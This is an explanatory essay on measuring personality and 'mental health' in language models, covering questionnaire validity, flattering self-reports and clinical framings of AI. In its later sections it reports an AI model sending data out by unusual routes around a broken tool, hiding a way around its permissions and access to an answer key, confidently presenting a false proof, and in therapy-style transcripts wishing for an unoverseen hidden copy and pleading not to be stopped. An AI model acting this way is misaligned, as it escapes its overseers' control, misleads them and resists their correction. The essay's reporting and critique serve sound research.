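A good hairdresser is also patient and interested in people, but capability scales don't measure these traits. Psychologists usually assess such traits with questionnaires in which people describe themselves, and researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this in *AI Psychometrics*. Models learn from text by many people, and that text contains traces of its writers' personalities, values and biases. They suggest that models may therefore, "metaphorically speaking", acquire traits too, and that these could affect what the models write.

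### How a Big Five questionnaire works

Most of these questionnaires measure the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood). Psychologists reasoned that people would have invented words for the differences in personality that matter most. They collected adjectives such as "talkative" and "irresponsible", asked people to rate themselves or others on them, and used factor analysis to find which ratings rose and fell together. In people, the resulting traits help predict behaviour and how well life goes.

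A questionnaire lists statements such as "I am the life of the party", and the respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some people agree with nearly everything, so the authors word many of the statements the other way round. Agreeing with "I am introverted" should lower a person's extraversion score, so the scorer flips that answer:

flipped answer = 6 − answer

The trait score is the average of the direct and flipped answers.

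Suppose a program answers 4 to every statement on a 1-to-5 scale, and half the statements for each trait are reverse-scored. The reversed answers count as 2, so the program averages 3 on all five traits. Any other constant answer would also average 3. Average human scores on these traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in a sample that Sühr and colleagues (2026) cite, so the program looks like an ordinary person. A researcher who compared only the averages would find a human-like personality in a program whose answers describe it as both outgoing and shy. The comparison is also nearly impossible to fail, because a score far from 3 could just mean the program has an unusual personality.

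Comparing answers to the two halves of the questionnaire reveals the program's inconsistency. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) subtracted the average flipped answer from the average direct one. The difference is 2 for the program and should be about 0 for a consistent respondent. They gave a 50-statement questionnaire to three models and compared the results with those of about a million people who had taken it online. The people averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored up to 1.5, further from 0 than all but a tiny fraction of people.

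### The case for measuring a model's personality

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough positive case in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 statements, and 11 questionnaires on related matters such as aggression and creativity.

Calculating correlations requires many respondents, so in one study, researchers used each model to simulate 1,250 respondents by varying the prompt. They combined 50 short biographies, five ways of introducing a questionnaire statement and five ways of presenting the answers. One biography began, "My favorite food is mushroom ravioli. I've never met my father." They put each statement in a separate prompt so that earlier answers could not affect later ones.

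Training to follow instructions made the models' answers much more consistent. PaLM 62B, a Google model without that training, scored between −0.55 and 0.67 on an index of reliability where 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. The trained version of the same model scored in the mid to high 0.90s. The training also raised the average correlation between matching traits on the two Big Five questionnaires from 0.05 to 0.87. The better models' results resembled those of people in other ways, too. For example, answers that indicated more agreeableness went with answers that indicated less aggression.

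A harder test is discriminant validity, or whether the five traits are distinct. Serapio-García and colleagues wanted correlations between matching traits on the two questionnaires to exceed those between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Five of the 18 models met that threshold, including GPT-4o with 0.48. GPT-3.5 scored 0.28.

The researchers then tried to set models' traits with prompts, using 104 adjectives and nine levels of intensity. For example, a prompt could ask for a character who was extremely silent or extremely talkative. In 11 of the 12 models tested, questionnaire scores followed the requested level closely, with average rank correlations of at least 0.80. For the largest PaLM model, going from the lowest level to the highest changed the score by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4.

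Questionnaire scores can be checked against a model's other writing. In one study, four models were prompted to play 2,250 characters and write social media posts as them, and a separate program rated the personality expressed in the posts. The ratings correlated with the characters' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

The correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its posts is good evidence that a prompt can shift both in the same direction, but much weaker evidence of a trait in the model. The same prompt shaped the answers and the posts, which is enough to make them correlate. If the trait level requested in the prompt correlates at 0.9 with the answers and at 0.75 with the posts, and nothing else connects the two, the answers and posts will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68. The real calculation is messier,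 because each prompt targeted only one of the five traits. The comparison with people also favours the models, because the prompts asked for characters at both extremes, while most people are somewhere in the middle, and a wider spread produces higher correlations.

### Five traits that fail to separate

When people answer a well-made Big Five questionnaire, factor analysis finds five clear groups of statements, one for each trait. Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-statement questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and looked for the same groups in their answers. They had each model answer as 100 different characters, described by details such as "I love to hike", and also without a character. They presented the statements both separately and in one long conversation. No model's answers formed the five groups under any of these conditions. People who agree with statements describing a trait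 also tend to disagree with statements describing its opposite, but only GPT-4's answers partly showed this pattern.

The usual measure of reliability gave no warning. It is Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised answers is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of statements about a trait and r is the average correlation between them. The table sets it beside an index of how well the five-trait model fits the answers, on which Sühr and colleagues wanted at least 0.95. The models' figures come from the long conversations in which they played characters.

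| Respondents | Average reliability (alpha) | Fit of the five-trait model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Llama 2's answers were more reliable than people's but fitted the five traits worst. Both can be true because Cronbach's alpha, the measure of reliability, doesn't depend on how statements about one trait correlate with statements about the others. If each trait has 12 statements with an average correlation of 0.5, alpha is 0.92. It would still be 0.92 if all 60 statements correlated with one another at 0.5, even though the questionnaire would then be measuring a single trait.

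The human answers didn't fit well either, and the figure for their fit comes from a different Big Five questionnaire. When Sühr and colleagues took one trait at a time, GPT-4's fit (0.78) was nearly the same as people's (0.79). When they split each trait into the three parts the questionnaire's designers had intended, the fit rose to 0.90 for people but fell to 0.55 for GPT-4.

These are old models, and GPT-4o later passed Serapio-García's test for distinct traits. Sühr and colleagues suggested that a longer questionnaire or a better model might produce better results. But in the experiment with conversational agents in *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026), a short Big Five questionnaire still had low reliability and gave no interpretable factors. A questionnaire written for artificial personality did give interpretable factors, and participants considered it more suitable than the Big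 Five questionnaire.

### Better answers under assessment

People tend to make themselves look good on personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do the same. They gave models a 100-statement questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new session for each batch. GPT-4's scores changed with batch size.

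| Trait | One statement at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Every score moved in the direction that people find desirable, by 1.20 standard deviations on average, which would take an average person past 88% of the population. The scores in the first column are all fairly close to 3, which is also what a respondent with no traits would get, so they don't establish that the first column shows GPT-4's real personality and the second a polished version.

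A habit of agreeing explains only part of the change in scores. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every statement, the change shrank by about half. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 needed only five statements to recognise a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one statement but was told it was taking such a survey, its scores changed about as much as when it saw five. This is the best evidence that recognising the test causes the change, because the model had no other statements to react to. Developers train models to give pleasant, helpful replies, so a model may simply have learned what a good answer to a personality test looks like, without any wish to impress.

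Going from one statement per prompt to ten moved GPT-4's scores by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98 and Llama 2's by only 0.18. A ranking of models by agreeableness can therefore depend on how many statements the researcher puts in each prompt.

### What models report and what they do

A questionnaire with odd factors and flattering answers could still be useful if it predicted behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether questionnaires did so for 12 models trained to follow instructions. The models completed a Big Five questionnaire and one about self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. They then did tasks that psychologists had linked to these traits in people. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them. In another, it answered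 a moral dilemma and then saw the question again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer to agree. Other tasks measured social bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. The direction was as expected 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only the Qwen result was clearly above chance. With 12 models, luck alone would produce at least one such result about a quarter of the time.

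The figures for individual models are a weak test of personality. They reflect how a model's answers and behavior vary together across runs, for example whether it took more risks in runs where it reported more extraversion. The differences between runs may be mostly noise, especially since Han and colleagues found that training to follow instructions made most self-reported traits more stable.

The experiment with prompted characters is more convincing, because it changed the self-reports a great deal. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores, but had little or no consistent effect on whether they gave in to the user. Telling them to be self-disciplined raised their self-regulation scores without changing how many cards they turned over. A person can be agreeable without giving in on a moral question, which could explain the weak effect on the first task but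 not the lack of effect in the card game.

The adjectives in the prompt changed the model's social media posts much more than its decisions in the card game. Writing a post is much closer to answering a questionnaire than playing the game is, because both involve describing a character in words, and the model can take those words from the prompt.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each with a task closer to ordinary use. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and advised people facing everyday dilemmas.

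The questionnaires passed some of the usual checks. Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the statements. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47), as happens in people. But reversing the order of the answer options changed many of the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the sexism statements, roughly the rate expected from picking at random.

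The scores also failed to predict behaviour. Models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but the letters it wrote for women emphasised warmth and generosity, qualities that can count against a candidate when employers want a leader. Within a family of models, the larger ones tended to get lower racism scores but give more biased housing advice.

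Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers the model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. This is plausible, and it would make such questionnaires worst at detecting the prejudices that developers have worked hardest to suppress. The study used only one task per questionnaire and too few models to estimate the correlations precisely. Still, an employer who used the sexism score to choose a model for writing references might well choose one that writes some of the most sexist references.

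The result also weakens part of Serapio-García's case, which had agreement between questionnaires among its main evidence of validity. Jung's questionnaires agreed with each other but did not predict what the models did.

### A description of a prompted character

The positive results still support a modest use of these questionnaires. A company that wants its tutoring chatbot to sound cheerful and patient can write a prompt, give the resulting character a questionnaire, ask readers to rate some of its replies, and check that both the scores and the ratings moved in the intended direction. It should also look for side effects. In Han's experiment, the prompt for self-discipline lowered agreeableness and openness. In Serapio-García's, a character with extremely low openness wrote posts with conservative political views, which nobody had requested.

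The company's findings apply to one character, produced by one model with a particular prompt and tested in a particular way. The company could accurately report that GPT-4o scored high on extraversion when told to be extremely talkative and given one statement at a time. Shortening this to "GPT-4o is an extravert" would be wrong, because another prompt makes the same model score as an introvert. One sentence of instructions can move the model's score by more than three points out of four. Psychologists would stop using a test if people's scores changed this easily, but in a model the change shows that the score depends largely on the prompt.

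*A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, the version of Serapio-García's study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, limits its claim of reliable and valid measurement to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". In *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, published by St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García says models change how they "mimic" personality depending on the user, and considers this a safety concern.

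### Questionnaires about machine traits

Perhaps the questionnaires fail because they cover the wrong traits. They include items such as being the life of the party, which means little for a chatbot, instead of things chatbots do, such as adding needless disclaimers. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

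Contreras wrote 300 items about habits such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail, and 25 models each answered every item 30 times. Contreras used factor analysis to identify five traits in the answers: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. All five had excellent reliability (at least 0.93) and mostly stayed the same when Contreras left out any one developer's models. The models then replied to 20 everyday prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the replies for the same five traits.

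The models' descriptions of themselves hardly matched people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.09. For guardedness, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, though with so few models the true figure could be zero. Even the models' self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words they wrote (a correlation of 0.12).

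Inconsistent human ratings can't explain the result for guardedness. The ratings had a reliability of 0.62, so even a perfect self-report would correlate with them at only about √0.62, or 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. The everyday prompts may have given the models few reasons to be guarded, but people still saw consistent differences between the models. So replacing human traits with machine ones doesn't fix the questionnaires, and the main problem seems to be asking models to describe themselves.

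Contreras also had three AI models rate the replies. For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference was barely significant, but it is a reason not to validate an AI questionnaire with AI raters alone.

### Machine Psychometrics

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes keeping psychology's methods of measurement but dropping its questionnaires. It defines traits by what a system does under controlled conditions, without assuming that the system is conscious or has feelings. For example, a system fails a test of suggestibility if it answers a question correctly but gives in when the user insists that the answer is wrong.

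The results form a "Machine Mindprint", a profile for one version of a system in one area of use. It covers eight things:

- whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy
- whether it keeps track of its sources
- how well it resists suggestion
- how stable it is across contexts
- whether its emotional tone suits the situation without manipulating the user
- how properly it uses tools
- how it drifts over time
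- "distributional grounding"

A "Trust Protocol" would then use the profile, along with checks of reliability and validity, to determine whether a hospital or bank should deploy the system.

Their treatment of made-up facts shows what this could add to an ordinary score. They borrow signal detection theory, which separates how well a system can tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones (its sensitivity) from how readily it answers when unsure (its criterion). The usual measure of sensitivity is

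d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of answerable questions that it answers, F is the share of unanswerable ones that it answers anyway, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve.

Suppose two systems each invent an answer to 30% of unanswerable questions. System A attempts 95% of the answerable questions, and system B attempts 30%. A's sensitivity is 1.64 − (−0.52), or about 2.2, and B's is 0. If developers made both systems cautious enough to invent answers to only 5% of the unanswerable questions, A would still attempt about 70% of the answerable ones, but B would attempt only 5%. A test that counted only invented answers would give the original systems the same score, even though A needs a stricter threshold and B needs to get better at recognising what it doesn't know.

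Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want to extend the two-parameter item response model to traits such as resistance to suggestion, although that model suits capabilities better than propensities. A test of resistance to suggestion would also have to include corrections that the system should accept, because a system that never changed its answer would get full marks for resisting false ones.

The Mindprint as a whole is untested. None of the eight chapters outlined in the paper's introduction is devoted to an experiment. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin cite other researchers' work on some parts of the profile, such as experiments showing that a misleading initial figure can sway a model's answers. Contreras's results don't count against the Mindprint, because it relies on behaviour instead of self-description. But Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin have yet to show that the eight parts are distinct,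 that repeated tests give the same profile, or that a hospital could use it to predict which system will invent a drug interaction.

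## Psychiatric diagnosis and talk of mental health in AI

A personality questionnaire describes traits that everyone has to some degree. A psychiatric diagnosis makes a stronger claim, that something has gone wrong. People now make such claims about AI systems. Researchers have reported models with severe anxiety scores, a journal has published a catalogue of 32 machine disorders, and in April 2026 an AI company published the findings of a psychiatrist who had spent about 20 hours with its model. (The phrase "AI psychosis" belongs to a different subject, the delusions of people who use chatbots.)

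### What a diagnosis presupposes

Psychiatrists have no blood test for most disorders, so they diagnose from what patients report and do. For generalised anxiety disorder, the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, requires excessive worry on most days for at least six months. The patient must find the worry hard to control and have at least three of six further symptoms, such as restlessness, tense muscles and poor sleep. The symptoms must also cause significant distress or interfere with the patient's life. A diagnosis therefore presupposes a pattern of symptoms, distress or impairment, a course over time, and some standard of normal function for judging whether the worry is excessive.

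A language model can easily produce the pattern of symptoms, at least in words. But it has no muscles, so any report of muscle tension is false, which is a reason to doubt its other answers too. Nobody knows whether a model can feel distress. Impairment is easier to establish, because a tester can count failed tasks.

The course of a disorder over time is harder to assess in a model. Clinical questionnaires ask about the past week or fortnight, but a model with fixed weights usually begins each conversation with no memory of the others. Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, replaced such phrases with "over your recent interactions with users", but a model without access to those interactions can't look back on them. A researcher could instead check whether a pattern recurs across many separate conversations. This is a reasonable substitute, but the researcher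 has to answer the question rather than the model.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025) uses a system's intended operation as the standard of normal function. It defines a "synthetic pathology" as a persistent, maladaptive departure from that operation that significantly impairs the system and goes beyond isolated errors or simple bugs. The same refusal to discuss politics could therefore count as a disorder in one company's chatbot and as healthy in another's. The standard is usually clear, but it lets developers decide what counts as healthy in their own products.

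Some machine faults come close to meeting all four requirements. Anthropic's report on its testing of Claude Mythos Preview, the *System Card* (2026), describes "answer thrashing". In roughly one training transcript in 10,000, the model set out to write one word or number, wrote another, noticed the mistake and made it again, with growing expressions of frustration. It usually recovered, but sometimes it returned an empty answer.

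Comparing this fault to a tic or a compulsion, as a clinician might, doesn't help engineers find its cause. Anthropic first blamed wrong answers in the training data. It then saw the same fault with variable names in code, and now suspects that the model had memorised certain sequences. Engineers need to know the cause because correcting wrong answers wouldn't fix a memorised sequence.

### Anxiety scores before and after distressing text

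Researchers began giving anxiety questionnaires to language models in 2023. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) found that six models had scores comparable to people's. Anxiety-inducing text changed the scores predictably and increased the models' biases, such as racism and ageism, on an existing benchmark. The more anxiety the text induced, the more the biases increased.

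In a 2025 study, *Assessing and Alleviating State Anxiety in Large Language Models*, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues also tested a treatment. GPT-4's anxiety score rose after it was given accounts of traumatic events and fell after it was given relaxation exercises. In a University of Zurich news release, team member Tobias Spiller suggests that this cheap method could make AI more stable when it is used to support people with mental illness. He also expects automated "therapeutic interventions" for AI to become a promising area of research.

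Even in people, a high questionnaire score is only a reason to investigate further. Suppose 5% of people have a disorder, and a questionnaire flags 90% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, it flags 45 with the disorder and 190 without, so someone with a high score has only a 19% chance of having the disorder.

A model's anxiety score rises after a frightening story because the story is still in the text the model is responding to. The score returns to normal when someone deletes the story, whereas a person may still be tense an hour after reading it. For most users, starting a new conversation is therefore better than giving the model a relaxation exercise. But a chatbot that supports trauma patients can't discard what they have told it, so calming text may be of some use there.

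The finding about bias matters more than the anxiety scores because it concerns what models do. It is good evidence that the emotional tone of a prompt can make a model's answers worse, but weaker evidence that anxiety is the cause, since the same text could raise the anxiety score and the bias separately. Researchers could test this with angry or hostile text. If such text increased bias just as much without raising the anxiety score, the score would explain little about the bias.

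A plain instruction can also make a model seem anxious. In *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, researchers told GPT-4 to mimic either an anxious or a non-anxious state while chatting with people. The anxious version sent more negative messages (by 1.58 standard deviations) and fewer positive ones (by 2.93). Those messages would not justify a diagnosis of GPT-4, and a long frightening story may work in much the same way as the instruction, by setting up a character.

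Researchers can study how emotional text affects a model without describing the model in clinical terms. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares three models' advice on a brain aneurysm that hasn't burst, for a patient anxious about either the treatment or the aneurysm bursting. When the patient feared bursting, Gemini 3 Pro opened with empathy in 85% of its answers, up from 40% when the patient feared treatment, and put its recommendation first in only 4.5%, down from 30%. Claude Opus 4.6 opened with empathy less often, in 28% of its answers, down from 48%. GPT-5.4 showed almost no empathy in either case but cited guidelines more often. A hospital could use these findings to choose a model or rewrite a prompt, but it wouldn't learn from each model's anxiety score which one delays the recommendation.

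### Models as therapy clients

Khadangi and colleagues, at the University of Luxembourg, cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. A researcher playing the therapist asked ordinary questions about the client's early years, relationships and work, and then gave the models about twenty psychological questionnaires.

The models described their training as a life story. Gemini compared its first stage of training to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It described the later stage, in which people rate a model's answers, as an adolescence with strict parents, and said that the testers who try to provoke bad behaviour had betrayed its trust. The therapist hadn't suggested any of these comparisons. Claude declined the role of patient, saying that it had no feelings to describe.

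Gemini also described a "specific memory" of an error about the James Webb telescope, which it said had changed its personality. The chatbot Bard, which ran on a much older model, did make this error, which helped reduce the value of Google's parent company by about $100 billion in 2023. Gemini 3's account could only have come from text about the event, so at least this part of its autobiography was not a memory.

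The questionnaire scores depended heavily on how the questions were presented. In its longest-thinking mode, ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 for anxiety and 80 out of 80 for worry when given one question at a time. Given each questionnaire all at once, it scored 0 for anxiety and 16 for worry, the lowest possible scores. This fits Salecha's earlier finding that models give more flattering answers when shown more of a personality test. But Gemini's Pro version scored high for anxiety either way, with 15 one question at a time and 19 all at once.

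In a later experiment, the team kept the questions the same and changed only the interviewer's manner, running 25 sessions with each manner. The anxiety questionnaire was the GAD-7, on which a score of 5 counts as mild anxiety in people, 10 as moderate and 15 as severe.

| Interviewer's manner | Average score | Sessions in the moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
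| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to engage with feelings | 0 | 0% |

The neutral average comes from a single point scored across all 25 sessions. The models could name the questionnaire in every session, so recognising the test can't explain the difference. A patient might hide some anxiety from a cold examiner, but is unlikely to hide all of it. As with the personality questionnaires, the score depends largely on the prompt.

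### The role-play explanation

The simplest explanation is that the models were role-playing. Their training text includes therapy blogs, trauma memoirs and case studies, so a model cast as a client can continue in that style. Khadangi and colleagues accept that this explains why a model can sound distressed, but doubt that it explains why the models kept returning to the same few themes, such as training, evaluation, restrictions and replacement. They tested the role-playing explanation in another 425 sessions.

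Some results rule out one version of the role-play explanation, in which the model gradually talks itself into a distressed character. The themes appeared in the first answer, and asking each question in a fresh chat still produced 96% as many of them overall. When the team banned technical words, explicit mentions of training fell from 17% of answers to 1%, while expressions of shame stayed at about 43%. When the models had to write about "the model" in unemotional language, the shame disappeared, but 60% of answers still mentioned training. When a performance review replaced therapy, 51% of answers mentioned training.

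Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a tendency to centre their accounts of themselves on the tension between being useful and being restricted. They claim that role-play can't explain the whole pattern, but they don't claim that the models suffer.

The evidence for that last claim is thin. Its training and restrictions are among the few biographical facts a language model has, so a model asked about its strengths and limits in a performance review would naturally mention them, whether or not it had any inner conflict. The stories sound like illness because of the shame and fear in them, which largely came and went with the setting, as one would expect of a role. By the team's own count, three of its ten test results fit role-play, seven are mixed and none contradicts it.

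The study still identifies a practical problem. A chatbot that describes itself as punished, ashamed and replaceable may lead a vulnerable user to start looking after it. A company can test for such replies and train them away without deciding whether its chatbot is ill.

### Thirty-two machine disorders

Watson and Hessami start from documented failures instead of asking models about their feelings. They sort these failures, along with some that might occur in future systems, into 32 disorders in seven groups, covering problems with knowledge, reasoning, following human intentions, self-description, using tools, spreading harmful ideas, and values. As in a psychiatric manual, each entry has diagnostic criteria and likely causes. It also has a human counterpart and suggested remedies. Six of them are:

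| Disorder | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Synthetic Confabulation | Makes up plausible facts |
| Obsessive-Computational Disorder | Gets stuck in needless loops of reasoning |
| Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome | Is too cautious to be useful |
| Parasitic Hyperempathy | Puts a user's comfort before accuracy |
| Symbiotic Delusion Syndrome | Builds up a delusion together with a user |
| Übermenschal Ascendancy | Discards human values as obsolete |

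Watson and Hessami stress that the terms are an analogy and that, as far as anyone can tell, machines don't suffer from mental illness. They think the analogy is useful because psychiatry has long experience of sorting complicated patterns of behaviour, and because engineers and policymakers need a common vocabulary. A system may state something false because it lacks the facts, because its reasoning has gone wrong or because it has invented a past for itself. People who call all three "hallucination" may look for the same remedy each time. *Machine Psychoanalysis*, from the American Psychoanalytic Association, makes the related criticism that many tests measure what AI can do but almost none measure whether it is developing in any deeper sense.

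To test whether people could apply the categories consistently, Watson and Hessami gave 12 colleagues 20 short cases and asked them to choose among three diagnoses for each. On average, 83.8% chose the most popular answer. If all 12 had chosen at random, the average would have been 48%, so agreement was above chance, but by less than the 83.8% figure might suggest. Some options also contained hints. For example, one case described a program "looping aimlessly", and one of its options included the explanation "Gets stuck in useless, repetitive reasoning loops".

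Two of the three experts in the group had an agreement score of 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Watson and Hessami reasonably call this preliminary evidence, and it concerns only reliability. Showing validity would require evidence that cases with the same label share a cause, predict the same later failures or respond to the same remedy.

Several of the 20 cases don't fit the framework's definition, which excludes simple bugs. In March 2023, for example, ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The cause was a fault in the ordinary software that stored the data, not in the language model. The framework's possible diagnoses included "Cross-Session Context Shunting", but retraining the model to correct such a disorder would not have fixed the leak.

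In another case, an AI system wrote a sorting routine that returned 2, 1, 2 when given 2, 1, 1. Watson and Hessami attribute this to "internal subagents optimizing conflicting goals", but a wrong answer from a sorting routine is no evidence of subagents. The psychiatric analogy introduced a cause that nobody had observed, which is the main danger critics see in such language.

### A broken tool and 847 attempts

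Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview include a case that fits one of these diagnoses fairly well. To answer a simple question, the model needed a tool that runs commands on a computer, but the tool was broken and returned nothing. The model tried 847 times, including by putting the output into file names, opening network ports and sending the output out in requests for web addresses. It wrote "This is getting desperate" in a code comment, and towards the end it drafted and redrafted an apology.

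An observer could call this Obsessive-Computational Disorder, or say that the model was anxious and compulsive. The label is short, connects the case with other programs that have run up large bills by looping, and gives testers a reason to look for loops elsewhere. Anthropic also found that an internal pattern linked to desperation built up over the attempts, and that in some other cases a similar rise came before the model cheated on a task. If that link holds up, describing the model as "desperate" helps to predict cheating, which a count of failed commands would not.

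Someone who read only the label "compulsive" wouldn't know that the tool was broken. They might also think the model repeated the same action 847 times, when it kept trying new ones. Nor would they learn that some of these attempts sent data out by unusual routes, which a security team would want to know.

The label also invites the wrong prediction that the model would keep trying even if the tool worked, as a person with a compulsion may check a working lock thirty times. The plain description suggests that Mythos Preview would have stopped as soon as the tool returned an answer. A tester could check this by repairing the tool halfway through. If the model stopped, the remedy would be to limit the number of attempts and train the model to report a broken tool early. If it carried on, the comparison with a compulsion would be more plausible.

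### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

The most thorough clinical assessment of an AI model so far is also in the system card for Mythos Preview. An outside psychiatrist, whom Anthropic doesn't name, assessed an early version of the model using a psychodynamic approach. A psychiatrist using this approach looks for unconscious patterns and emotional conflicts behind a patient's behaviour, and encourages the patient to say whatever comes to mind, even if it is impolite or makes no sense.

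The psychiatrist held three or four half-hour sessions a week, grouped into blocks of four to six hours. Each block was one continuous conversation, but no memory carried over from one block to the next. The sessions totaled about 20 hours.

The psychiatrist found three core concerns: loneliness and discontinuity, uncertainty about identity, and a felt compulsion to perform and earn its worth. The model's main emotional states were curiosity and anxiety. Its personality was consistent with "a relatively healthy neurotic organization". Psychodynamic clinicians use "neurotic" for the healthiest of three levels of personality organization, above borderline and psychotic. The model could tell external reality from its own thoughts, controlled its impulses well and tolerated mixed feelings, but it worried too much and monitored itself closely. The psychiatrist found no psychosis or severe personality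 disturbance. Only one mild feature, a somewhat diffuse identity, suggested the borderline level.

The psychiatrist also wrote a test of psychological defences, such as denial or blaming others for one's own feelings. It had 400 emotionally charged prompts and 75 controls, and another Claude model scored the answers. Mythos Preview showed a defence in 2% of its answers, compared with 4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 15% for Claude Opus 4. The improvement since Opus 4 is too large to be luck, but the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 could plausibly be chance, since 2% and 4% of 400 prompts are only about 8 and 16 answers.

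Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and says that the psychodynamic concepts helped to interpret the sessions but are not evidence that the model's underlying processes resemble a person's. Even so, some of the findings, which would be discoveries about a human patient, seem to restate known facts about the model in clinical language. The model really was discontinuous, since it lost its memory after each block. The psychiatrist found it "hyper-attuned to the therapist's every word", but a language model computes its replies from every word in its input. The compulsion to earn its worth may be only a result of its developer training it to be helpful.

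The psychiatrist's predictions are more informative because they could turn out to be wrong. One was that the model would probably evaluate its own behaviour and reasoning accurately. Anthropic's other tests give some reason to doubt this. When the model was given an algebraic inequality that can't be proved, it eventually presented an incorrect proof with confidence. Eleos AI Research, which studies AI welfare, held 259 interviews with two other early versions and ran automated tests. Among harmless tasks, the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted its choices.

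The psychiatrist noted no unethical or antisocial behaviour. Yet Anthropic's safety tests include cases where the model hid a way around its permissions and hid that it had access to an answer key. A clinician who only talks to a model is unlikely to see this.

A second psychiatrist could have shown whether the findings depended on who made the assessment. It would also help to prompt the model to play a deeply disturbed character and have the same psychiatrist assess it without knowing about the prompt. If the diagnosis changed with the prompt, as the anxiety scores changed with the interviewer's manner, it would describe a character rather than the model's weights.

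### "Psychologically settled"

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was "probably the most psychologically settled model we have trained to date". It based this on the psychiatrist's findings, the Eleos interviews, its own automated interviews, behavioural tests and measurements of emotion-related patterns inside the network. The comparison is only with earlier Claude models, so it doesn't place Mythos Preview on a scale shared with people or other companies' models.

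A model described as "settled" may also report negative feelings. In the automated interviews, the model rated its feelings about aspects of its situation as mildly negative in 43% of answers and mildly positive in 34%. The improvement was mostly in consistency. The model gave similar answers in different interviews, and leading questions swayed it less than they had swayed many earlier models. Anthropic also described this as a stable and coherent view of itself, although the psychiatrist had listed uncertainty about identity as a core concern. Both can be right, since a model can express the same uncertainty every time. But a reader who saw only the word "settled" would not expect the psychiatrist's prediction that the model would carry distress rooted in fear of failure and probably suppress it to perform.

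Two months later, in June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 used the word again, describing the new model as "presenting as very psychologically settled". This time there was no psychiatrist's assessment. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, Mythos 5 rated its feelings about its situation at 4.51 on average, compared with 4.43 for Mythos Preview and 4.38 for Claude Opus 4.8.

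Anthropic also published three transcripts in which an automated tester played a therapist with Mythos 5. In one, the model asked the company to thank it by name. In another, it expressed a wish for a hidden copy of itself that would run without oversight. In the third, it pleaded with the company not to stop running it. Anthropic called these opinions concerning and chose them as examples of the model drifting from its usual character, though its tests suggest such drift is rare. "Settled" therefore describes the model's usual character in ordinary interviews, and may not apply to what the same weights produce after a long therapy-style conversation.

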